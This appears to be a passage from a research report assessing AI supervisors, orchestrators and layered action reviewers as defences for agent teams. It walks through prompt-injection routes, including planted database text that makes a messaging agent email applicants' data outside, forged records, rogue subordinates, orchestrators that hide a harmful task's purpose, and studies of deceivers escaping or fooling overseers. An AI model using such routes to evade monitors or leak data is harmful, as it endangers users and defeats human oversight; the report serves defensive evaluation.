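The main agents were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, and the supervisor ran on Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash. For indirect injection, Ying and colleagues used 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, and presented the planted instructions in seven styles. The most effective style gave these results:

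| Agent and supervisor | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.14% | 57.74% | 85.00% |
| GPT-4o with AgentVisor | 0.69% | 63.75% | 85.00% |
| GLM-4.7 alone | 15.18% | 88.67% | 87.50% |
| GLM-4.7 with AgentVisor | 0.91% | 87.07% | 90.00% |

For GPT-4o, the supervisor stopped about 98% of the successful attacks, and the agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack than it did without the supervisor. This may be because a distracted agent can fail at its real task as well as doing the attacker's. The gains in the last column mean little. All the no-attack results for these tasks are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 tasks, so GLM-4.7's improvement could be a single extra task.

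The other six styles of attack succeeded against GPT-4o only 2% to 4% of the time without a supervisor, so there was little to prevent. When the attack added the planted task with no disguise, AgentVisor cut the success rate only from 2.78% to 1.69%, and the share of users' tasks completed fell from 76% to 65%. The large benefit in the overall averages came mostly from one style of attack.

Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so that the agent can recognise it, achieved a lower attack success rate than AgentVisor. It cut GPT-4o's rate on the most effective attack style to 0.28% without a supervisor. But the agent then completed only 62.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 85% under AgentVisor. A filter that looks for injected text let through 3.55% of the attacks, and the agent completed only 40% of its ordinary tasks. In this experiment, the supervisor's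 main advantage was that the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks.

Most of that advantage came from the chance to revise a call. Under indirect attack, GPT-4o completed 13% of tasks when the supervisor only blocked calls, compared with 67% when the supervisor explained its refusal. Allowing two or three rounds of revision instead of one barely helped, and the attack success rate stayed the same. With reviews, tasks took about 1.4 times as long without an attack and 1.7 times as long under an indirect one.

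Both agents are much weaker than today's, and the attacks were standard, hand-written ones that had been public for some time. Ying and colleagues did try instructions aimed at the supervisor itself. None succeeded, and the agent still completed 87% of its tasks. With a supervisor that could read the outside text, the agent completed only 54%, because that supervisor blocked legitimate work along with the attacks. This is useful evidence for isolating the supervisor from outside text, but the attackers used ready-made instructions and didn't keep revising them until one worked.

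### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that strong adaptive attacks can get past defences against prompt injection. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks may therefore depend as much on the attacks as on the defence.

An attack success rate can be low because the attacker is weak, as results in Anthropic's system card show. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer Claude models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

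Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, since the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know that much about their target. Still, the result strengthens the case for a reviewer, because an agent that falls for 91% of attacks needs one far more than an agent that falls for 0.09%. The system card reports how the probes did against the stronger attacker but not how auto mode's action reviewer did, so there is no published rate for the reviewer in the situation where it would matter most. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied a monitor that reviews coding agents' actions inside Anthropic before they run, and found vulnerabilities in every version it tested.

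The results for the probes show that repeated attacks can get past a safeguard even when it stops most of them. With Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attack on its use of a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

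The same reasoning applies to the 69% reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 14 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success against the agent with full access, and about 50 under Auto-review. An attacker who can send a planted email to thousands of companies can easily make 50 attempts, but one targeting a single company's agent may not be able to, because failed attempts can reveal the attack. Action reviewers help expose attackers because each refusal leaves a record, and both Codex and Claude Code interrupt an agent's unsupervised work after repeated refusals.

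## Does an orchestrator make a team of agents safer?

An orchestrator relies mostly on its subordinates' reports, not on the web pages and files they have read. This keeps planted text away from it, much as isolation does for a reviewer, but only until a report arrives, because the report can contain the planted text or a false claim taken from it.

### How a document becomes an order

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that subordinates can pass an outsider's request to an orchestrator as trusted output, even when the individual agents resist injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, traced how planted text can then reach other agents. In their example, a user asks a team to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. The team has an orchestrator, an agent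 that reads the company's database and an agent that sends messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack then went like this:

1. The database agent fetched the records and returned them to the orchestrator, with the planted instruction among them.
2. The orchestrator had the records summarised, and the instruction survived in the summary.
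3. The orchestrator ordered the messaging agent to send the summary to Julie, and pasted the summary into the order.
4. The messaging agent read all of this as its instructions. It messaged Julie, and also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

The orchestrator, the database agent and the messaging agent all ran CaMeL, a defence based on the dual-LLM pattern. In CaMeL, a planning model reads only the user's instructions and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent will use, while a second model handles outside text. The planted text therefore never took control of the database agent or the orchestrator, which followed the same programs as they would have without the attack. But a subordinate treats the agent that calls it as its user, so the messaging agent's planning model received the planted text as part of its trusted instructions.

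Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for teams of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agents can use one result in the next request, some ordinary task will put that data into another agent's instructions, even if every agent is secure on its own. Using one subordinate's result to instruct another is most of what an orchestrator does, so a company can't avoid the problem just by choosing better agents.

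However, it was rare in their tests. They ran five models through 949 attack cases each, using AgentDojo tasks adapted for teams. With no special defence, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. With CaMeL protecting each agent separately, the average fell to 0.2%, or about nine of 4,745 runs. In all of those, outside text became another agent's instructions. The benchmark's attacks were not adaptive, and an attacker who knew about this route could presumably use it more often.

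### Orders that look like the user's own

The same confusion can mislead an action reviewer that watches a subordinate. Claude Code's reviewer checks the user's messages for authorisation, but inside a subordinate, the orchestrator's order takes the place of those messages. Suppose a user asks for help tidying a project, and the orchestrator decides on its own to have a subordinate delete an old database. The subordinate's reviewer would see an order to delete the database, followed by a command that does so, and the deletion would look fully authorised.

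In Anthropic's Claude Code, a reviewer checks each task when the main agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the real user asked for. The reviewer can block the delegation. If it goes ahead, the subordinate's actions go through the same checks as the main agent's. When the subordinate finishes, the reviewer reads its full history of actions, because planted text may have taken over the subordinate even if its original task was harmless. If the reviewer finds a problem then, Claude Code adds a security warning to the results but still delivers them.

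Anthropic doesn't explain why the second check only warns. One likely reason is that a report can't do harm until the orchestrator acts on it, and the reviewer will still check any risky command that follows. Discarding the results would also waste the subordinate's work whenever the check raised a false alarm. But the warning works only if the orchestrator heeds it. The check may also miss a subordinate that is fooled by a forged record and repeats it, since none of the subordinate's actions would look wrong.

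The way an orchestrator divides up a task can also make it harder for subordinates to refuse a bad order. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, compared five team designs, mostly on harmful requests from users. Some orchestrators gave out one small step at a time, such as a single click, so the subordinate couldn't tell what the steps were for. In one case, the orchestrator recognised the malicious aim while planning, but the work went ahead anyway. In another design, a subordinate received the whole request and refused it, so the orchestrator gave the job to a different subordinate, which completed it. These users were misusing their own agents, but an orchestrator fooled by an outsider could hide the purpose of its orders in the same way, or keep asking until a subordinate agreed.

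Confusion over who gave an order also caused a security flaw in the public code repository for Google's kit for building agents in Python. One agent there sorted changes proposed by the public, and more powerful agents were supposed to obey only trusted members of the project. But the sorting agent posted its comments from an account that had a trusted member's status. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported that an outsider could manipulate the sorting agent into posting a comment that set a more powerful agent to work. The system accepted the comment because it checked only which account had posted it.

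Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, demonstrated this in a copy of Google's set-up. Another researcher had already manipulated the real sorting agent, but only into posting a test phrase. Lisichkin's demonstration produced a convincing but false record that a proposed change had passed review. Google replied that a human maintainer would still have had to merge the change, and it strengthened the repository's defences. Shortly after the initial discovery, Google had added another pair of agents with the same flaw. According to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), Google has deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

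### A careful orchestrator with a careless reader

Companies often pair a strong orchestrator with cheaper subordinates, hoping that the strong model will catch the weak ones' mistakes. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers. The genuine record was in a folder of files, alongside one or more forgeries that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

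In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker subordinate was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180 for three of the tests.

| Test | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model works alone | Orchestrator uses weaker subordinate | Orchestrator uses equally strong subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
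| Claude Code, forged note from a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, forged note from a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

An orchestrator was almost never wrong when it read the files itself, but it was wrong in up to 42% of cases when it relied on a weaker agent to read them. The errors almost disappeared when the subordinate was as strong as the orchestrator, so delegation alone can't explain them.

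Wang and Mannby conclude that a team is only as safe as its weakest agent. That is slightly too strong, because the team made far fewer errors than Haiku alone in the test with several forgeries. The similar totals in the first row are also a little misleading, because the team didn't repeat a fixed set of Haiku's mistakes. Haiku alone had correctly answered 15 of the 20 questions that the team got wrong. Even when the researchers repeated the same measurement, though, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

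The subordinate's omissions were part of the problem. When Opus read the several forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue line all 180 times. Haiku mentioned the missing line in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus accepted the false answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report didn't mention it. But Opus also accepted the false answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report did, so the orchestrator contributed to the errors too. That is discouraging for any safeguard that attaches a warning to a subordinate's report. The omissions may not be the full explanation, however, because they made no clear difference in the test with the archivist's note.

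The orchestrator's position also seems to make it more trusting. Models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a subordinate's result (102 of 120), but 46% of the time when the same report, word for word, arrived as a message from a fellow agent (18 of 39). In another simulation, a fooled agent passed its conclusion to a second model, which had to write the final answer. The five models tested in that role repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, but made no errors in 780 cases when they also received the original record.

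These tests favour the single agent in some ways. Wang and Mannby designed forgeries that a careful reader could catch. GPT-5.6 Sol fell for a different forgery, a false correction notice, in 172 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, so using a subordinate could hardly have made the result worse. When the researchers removed the two clues from this notice, Opus failed in 175 of 180 cases, as one would expect from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about indistinguishable claims. The researchers also made the orchestrators delegate, but in ordinary use an orchestrator could open the file itself. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where checking the original took a single search.

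Two simple remedies worked well in a small test of 40 questions, 15 of which the team got wrong without them. Requiring the subordinate to quote the original record reduced the wrong answers to 3, and adding a checker that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The difference between the two remedies could easily be due to chance. A team that distrusts its files might also reject genuine corrections, so a company should test both remedies on records that haven't been manipulated before relying on them.

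### Hierarchical and flat teams

The best-known evidence in favour of hierarchy comes from tests with faulty agents, not outside attackers. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Two were hierarchical, two were flat teams whose agents talked as equals, and two were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next. The teams wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged written answers. The researchers made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

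Faults reduced performance by 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Losses also depended on the type of task, at 22.6% in coding but only 4.7% in translation, where small errors do less damage.

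Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did better because the agent at the top saw several answers to the same problem. In one of these systems, two agents debated and a third judged them. An orchestrator that gives each subordinate a different part of the task has no second answer to compare. If only one agent reads the printing firm's invoice, the orchestrator can't check the account number against another agent's reading. The benefit therefore seems to come from duplicated work, and a company that adds an orchestrator without duplicating work shouldn't expect it.

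Faults also did slightly more damage in agents higher up the hierarchy. In one team, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In a linear team, adding an agent that inspected and corrected every message raised the coding score from 43.3 to 74.4, close to the team's score of 76.2 without faults. The faulty agent had instructions to hide its mistakes from the other agents, so the inspector had to overcome some deception. But the inspector could read the code containing the mistakes, whereas an orchestrator may never see the document behind a false report.

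A determined attacker can also choose which agent to target and keep arguing for a particular answer. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied an agent that tries to persuade its team of a wrong answer and never changes its mind. They borrowed a model from sociology in which each honest agent's opinion settles somewhere between its own starting view and the views it hears from others. The symbol ψ is the weight it gives to others, from 0 to 1. If the attacker controls the hub of a team of N agents, and the rest hear only from the hub, then:

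attacker's share of the team's final opinion = 1/N + (N − 1)/N × ψ

The first term is the attacker's own opinion, and the second is its pull on the other agents. In a team of six where ψ is 0.5, an attacker at the hub has a 58% share. The same model gives 31% in a flat team where all agents listen equally to one another, and 23% if the attacker is one of five subordinates around an honest hub. Abedini and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for any team of three or more. They also prove that, with equal listening, adding honest agents shrinks the attacker's share towards zero if it is in a flat team or is a subordinate, but never below ψ if it is the hub.

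An honest orchestrator therefore limits the influence of a bad subordinate, but a corrupted one is worse than having no orchestrator. The 23% figure also assumes that the hub gives equal weight to all five subordinates. If it relied almost entirely on the attacker, as an orchestrator might when only one agent has read the document, the attacker's share would rise to nearly 42%. The researchers found that the model closely matched how real teams of language models changed their answers, but those agents were debating a question and could not give each other orders.

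An orchestrator that starts out honest may still lose control of its team. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six current models as supervisors. They found that a rogue subordinate could get all six to involve it in work outside its role, up to 93% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Removing the orchestrator doesn't solve the problem either. *DecArena* (2026) tested teams in which agents passed requests to their neighbours with nobody in charge. When some agents deliberately forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour, the team's success score fell from 53.7 to 3.2. Giving the agents conflicting advice about where to send requests lowered the score from 53.7 to 27.2.

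### Defences around the orchestrator

If the weakness lies in how agents pass messages, a company can put its defences there instead of trying to make the orchestrator more suspicious. Paul and Nandy (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, using a team that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed five agents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tried 50 attacks through each of 14 routes. Three routes went through the user's input, four through documents and other tool results, and four through messages between agents. The other three manipulated how the orchestrator coordinated the team, for example by making it send work to the wrong agent.

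The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time when the agents had only written instructions to protect them. The researchers then added four defences:

- **Signed messages.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Agents quarantine any message without a valid signature.
- **Checks at each boundary.** Software checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and a small classifier looks for text that reads like an instruction.
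- **Limited tools.** Each agent can use only the tools its role requires. This is a fixed limit, so an attacker who fully controls the document agent still can't make it run code.
- **Traffic monitoring.** A separate agent compares the flow of messages with a map of what is normal, and flags unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences.

The table gives the attack success rate for each defence on its own. The last column is an average across all 14 routes, calculated from the other four columns.

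| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Checks at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
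| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy give the combined rate as 4.2%, but their figures for the four groups average 3.2%. Either way, the four defences together stopped most of the attacks, although none alone cut the overall rate by even half. None of them makes the orchestrator itself more watchful. The traffic monitor comes closest to being another supervisor, but it mainly detects messages that depart from the expected pattern and cannot give orders.

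Two of the results for individual defences are hard to explain. Signing alone stopped about nine in ten attacks through messages between agents, even though a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and a fooled agent can sign a false report. The boundary checks inspect those same messages but didn't reduce these attacks at all. The tests used models from 2024 and a fixed set of attacks. The defences added only 0.2 seconds to a typical job and the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but the researchers don't report how many legitimate tasks the team still completed.

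Peters-Gill and colleagues protect messages more strictly. In their version of CaMeL, the orchestrator must send its order and its data separately, and software rejects any order that contains text from a tool. In the example with Julie, the messaging agent's planning model would receive an order to send the attached content, but not the content itself. With this change, none of the attacks in their tests succeeded.

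Most of the drop in performance comes from protecting the individual agents. On a separate set of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating orders from data lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

This separation stops planted text from adding a new action to an agent's plan, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true. A forged record would pass through the data channel unchanged, and a payment agent could still send the right amount to the fraudster's account. CaMeL can also track where each piece of data came from and enforce rules based on its source, so a company could allow payments only to account numbers from its own supplier record. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules.

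## Does adding more layers of supervision help?

In Paul and Nandy's tests, four defences together stopped far more attacks than any of them did alone. But adding a second supervisor can make a system either stricter or more lenient, depending on whose verdict counts when the two disagree.

### Vetoes and appeals

Suppose a company has two action reviewers, each of which misses 10% of fraudulent payments and blocks 5% of honest ones. Under a veto rule, either reviewer can block a payment. Under an appeal rule, the second reviewer checks only the payments the first blocked, and can release them.

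If the reviewers' errors are independent, a fraud gets past a veto only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time (10% × 10%). But an honest payment goes through only when both approve it, so false alarms rise from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). With an appeal, the system stops a fraud only when both reviewers block it, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²), while false alarms fall to 0.25% (5% × 5%).

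Real reviewers share some of their errors. Suppose the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first one's errors, so that both miss the same 6% of frauds and block the same 3% of honest payments. With a veto, the miss rate is 6% and the false-alarm rate is 7% (5% + 5% − 3%). With an appeal, the miss rate is 14% (10% + 10% − 6%) and the false-alarm rate is 3%.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
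|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Veto | 1% | 9.75% | 6% | 7% |
| Appeal | 19% | 0.25% | 14% | 3% |

When two reviewers share errors, each rule has smaller benefits and smaller drawbacks, because a second reviewer that mostly agrees with the first changes few decisions. If the two were identical, the second would change no decisions under either rule.

When any supervisor can veto an action, adding supervisors blocks more legitimate actions. Seven independent reviewers that each wrongly flag 5% of honest payments would together block about 30% of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a chatbot with seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

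Some supervisors can go further than an appeal and replace a decision with their own. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with two small open models. The task was to pick the policy closest overall to what seven people wanted, without straying too far from the wishes of one protected person. A reviewer running on the same model then recommended a policy. When its recommendation automatically replaced the original choice, 85 of 96 correct choices became incorrect, and this happened with both models.

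Under a narrower rule, the reviewer could replace a choice only by giving figures that proved the choice broke the protected person's limit and the replacement didn't. Software checked the figures. With this rule, the reviewer spoiled no correct choices and repaired just as many violations as under the broader rule. However, it couldn't improve choices that were acceptable but not the best. On these tasks, one model missed only 2 improvements in 96 and the other missed 6, but on a second set, about choosing public projects, they missed 49 and 84.

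Telling the reviewers explicitly that they could keep a choice worked less reliably. One model then kept all 48 correct choices, while the other replaced all 48. Both models are far weaker than today's and nobody was attacking them, but the experiment gives a reason to let a supervisor act only on what it can prove.

### Auto mode's two stages

The action reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no verdict without any reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage reads the same text, with an instruction to reason carefully, and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three collections of actions when it launched auto mode.

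| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions are the cases mentioned earlier in which agents did more than their users wanted, and they were not attacks. The 1,000 artificial cases were attempts, many of them disguised, to send sensitive data outside.

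The second stage is good at telling harmless actions from data theft. It released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the first stage had blocked (95%), but only 39 of the 982 thefts (4%). It did worse on the overeager actions, releasing about 11% of those the first stage had caught, probably because a reviewer that reasons at length has more chances to find something that resembles the user's consent. But there were only 52 cases, so the rise in misses comes from about five actions.

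Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions were overeager in this way. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one harmful one. With both stages, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and miss about two harmful ones. The second stage would therefore prevent roughly 810 needless refusals but would let through one extra harmful action. That would be worthwhile if the extra action deleted a test file, but not if it deleted a customer database.

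After a needless refusal, the agent usually only has to retry, but auto mode interrupts its work after twenty refusals. At the stricter first stage's 8.5% false-alarm rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Users who keep getting interrupted may turn the reviewer off.

### Layers that see different things

Auto mode has another layer, a screen that reads what the action reviewer can't. Before a web page, a file or a command's output enters the agent's context, the screen scans it for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning telling the agent to be suspicious of the text and return to the user's request. The screen doesn't block anything, so false alarms do little harm, but its warnings help only if the agent follows them.

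In the earlier example of the file containing a request for stored passwords, the screen reads the file and the action reviewer sees only the upload command. The attacker therefore has to write text that gets past the screen and persuades the agent, and the resulting action must also look like something the user wanted. A second copy of the action reviewer would add much less protection, because it would read the same command and probably make the same mistake.

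Anthropic says that getting past both layers is "significantly harder than either alone". This is plausible for stolen passwords, but the fraudster's polite note about the printing firm's new bank account could get past both.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a Claude model combined with fixed rules missed fewer harmful actions than two Claude models combined. Several AI judges and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text reviewed 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those Claude models together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent.

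The same pattern held for larger stacks. Three Claude models together failed to stop 32 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stopped 13 of the 32, while adding the fixed rules stopped 28. These counts treat an action that a judge refers to a person as one it failed to stop. Counted that way, GPT-5.5's own miss rate was 9.8%, but it falls to 1.4% if a person catches everything it refers. A cautious judge therefore gives a company much less protection if nobody is assigned to review its referrals.

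A different kind of layer also has to be good at detecting harmful actions. The rules missed 53% of the harmful cases in cloud systems and other areas they didn't cover. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker either, and an attacker who knows the rules' patterns can avoid them.

Adding more judges of the same kind quickly stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label 1,000 pieces of text, and estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

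independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1 ÷ 0.39). *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check product descriptions and found them worth about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped somewhat.

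When reviewers check answers one after another, the mistakes that reach the fifth reviewer have already fooled the first four, so they are unusually likely to fool the fifth too. Han (2026) describes this mathematically in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In Han's example, half of an agent's answers are wrong, and each reviewer lets through 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the reviewers' errors were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed all five would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the figure falls to 95.3%, so about one passed answer in 21 is wrong, rather than one in 400.

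If there are some mistakes that none of the reviewers can ever catch, adding reviewers can't raise reliability above a fixed ceiling:

highest reliability = right ÷ (right + wrong × share of wrong answers that nobody catches)

If half the answers start out wrong and reviewers can never catch 5% of those, the share of surviving answers that are right can't exceed 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 95.2%. These calculations assume that reviewers never reject a right answer. When they do, Han shows that a long enough chain can make the surviving answers less reliable, because it may remove right answers faster than the most convincing wrong ones. This is theory, but the practical advice is consistent with Yang's measurements. Once reviewers make many of the same errors, a company should change what the next layer reads or how it works before adding another copy.

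### Who checks the top supervisor?

If one AI supervisor needs another to watch it, the second seems to need a third. Adding layers only moves this problem to the top supervisor, which also depends on those below it to pass up the right cases. Auto mode's careful second stage, for instance, never reviews an action that the quick first stage allowed.

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that the lowest layer of supervision can matter most. They built a medical safety system with three tiers, modelled on nurses, doctors and specialists, in which each tier could pass a case up. Removing the first tier's agents reduced safety more than removing any other tier's. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. Safety fell as the researchers added agents told to play down risks and resist passing cases up, but less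 than in two rival designs. The study tested 2025 models on medical safety questions, so it is weak evidence about payment fraud, but it suggests that companies may be wrong to save their best model for the top tier.

A more capable top supervisor might not be a better monitor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on a task on which a 20-line program could achieve the best possible accuracy. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of that. The shortfall had no detectable link to how capable the models were, although nine models are too few to rule one out. Giving seven of them the right procedure raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

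Researchers have studied chains of supervisors mainly for a different danger, an AI system that is more capable than its overseer and tries to escape control. They hope that a trusted weak system can oversee a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it, and rated each model in each role with Elo, the rating system used in chess. If the deceiver's rating is d points higher than the overseer's:

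chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chain of supervision works only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 Elo points more capable than the first overseer, and equally capable models each win half the time. With a single step, the overseer wins 9% of the time. Adding an intermediate system halfway between them raises the overseer's chance at each step to 24%, but the chance of winning both steps is only 6%, so the extra layer makes supervision less likely to succeed.

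If the game favours the overseer by 400 points when the two are equally capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76), but four steps succeed only 52% of the time. Extra layers therefore help only when overseeing is easier than deceiving, and adding too many reduces the benefit.

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to four games. The table gives the chance that oversight succeeds at every step of the chain when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps.

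| Game | The overseer's task | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. In all four games, the chances of success generally fell further as the gap grew.

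Engels and colleagues tested single steps of supervision and calculated these percentages for whole chains without running them. They assumed that the steps were independent, that skill kept rising in a straight line with general ability, and that each system could be trusted once it had passed. They measured general ability by people's ratings of chatbots, and the deceivers were models instructed to deceive. The percentages don't apply to a company's action reviewer, which can be at least as capable as the agent it checks and usually faces an agent that an outsider has fooled, not one that is plotting. But the main lesson, that every step has to work, still applies to a chain of ordinary supervisors that each rely on the one below.

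Later work has had better results by combining weak overseers. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a group of weaker models restrained a stronger, hostile agent, and the system adjusted its strictness to keep harmful actions near a target of 10%. The rates were 9.7% on software tasks and 10.9% in text adventures. The method's guarantee assumes that somebody can tell after each step whether the action did harm, so the problem of who supervises the top supervisor now applies to whoever makes that judgement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using this family of methods in production.

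A company can also end the chain with something other than a model. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model translates the user's wishes into formal rules and extracts the relevant facts, then a mathematical solver checks whether the facts satisfy the rules. This method did 16.6% better on average than AI judges. An attacker can't persuade the solver to change its verdict, but might still mislead the model that supplies the rules and facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which a rejection by ordinary software overrides an AI's approval.

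### The supervisor as a new target

Each layer adds delay and expense. Auto mode limits both by having the first stage produce a single word and the second stage reuse nearly all of the first one's processed input. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that saves model calls by applying fixed rules first. A model reviews only what the rules can't settle, which is 13.8% of the total, and the most thorough reviewer handles 1.4%. However, an attack that the rules classify as harmless never reaches a model.

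Passing more cases up to a person can also reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as alarms increase, and in that model safety falls once the system sends too many. This result follows from the assumption about tiredness, not from data on real people.

A more serious problem is that an extra supervisor gives attackers another model to trick, often one with more authority than the agent below it. Katherine Long's forged board minutes succeeded by convincing Seymour Cash after Claudius had flagged them as suspicious. A supervisor that directs twenty agents is an even more valuable target, since fooling it once could misdirect them all.

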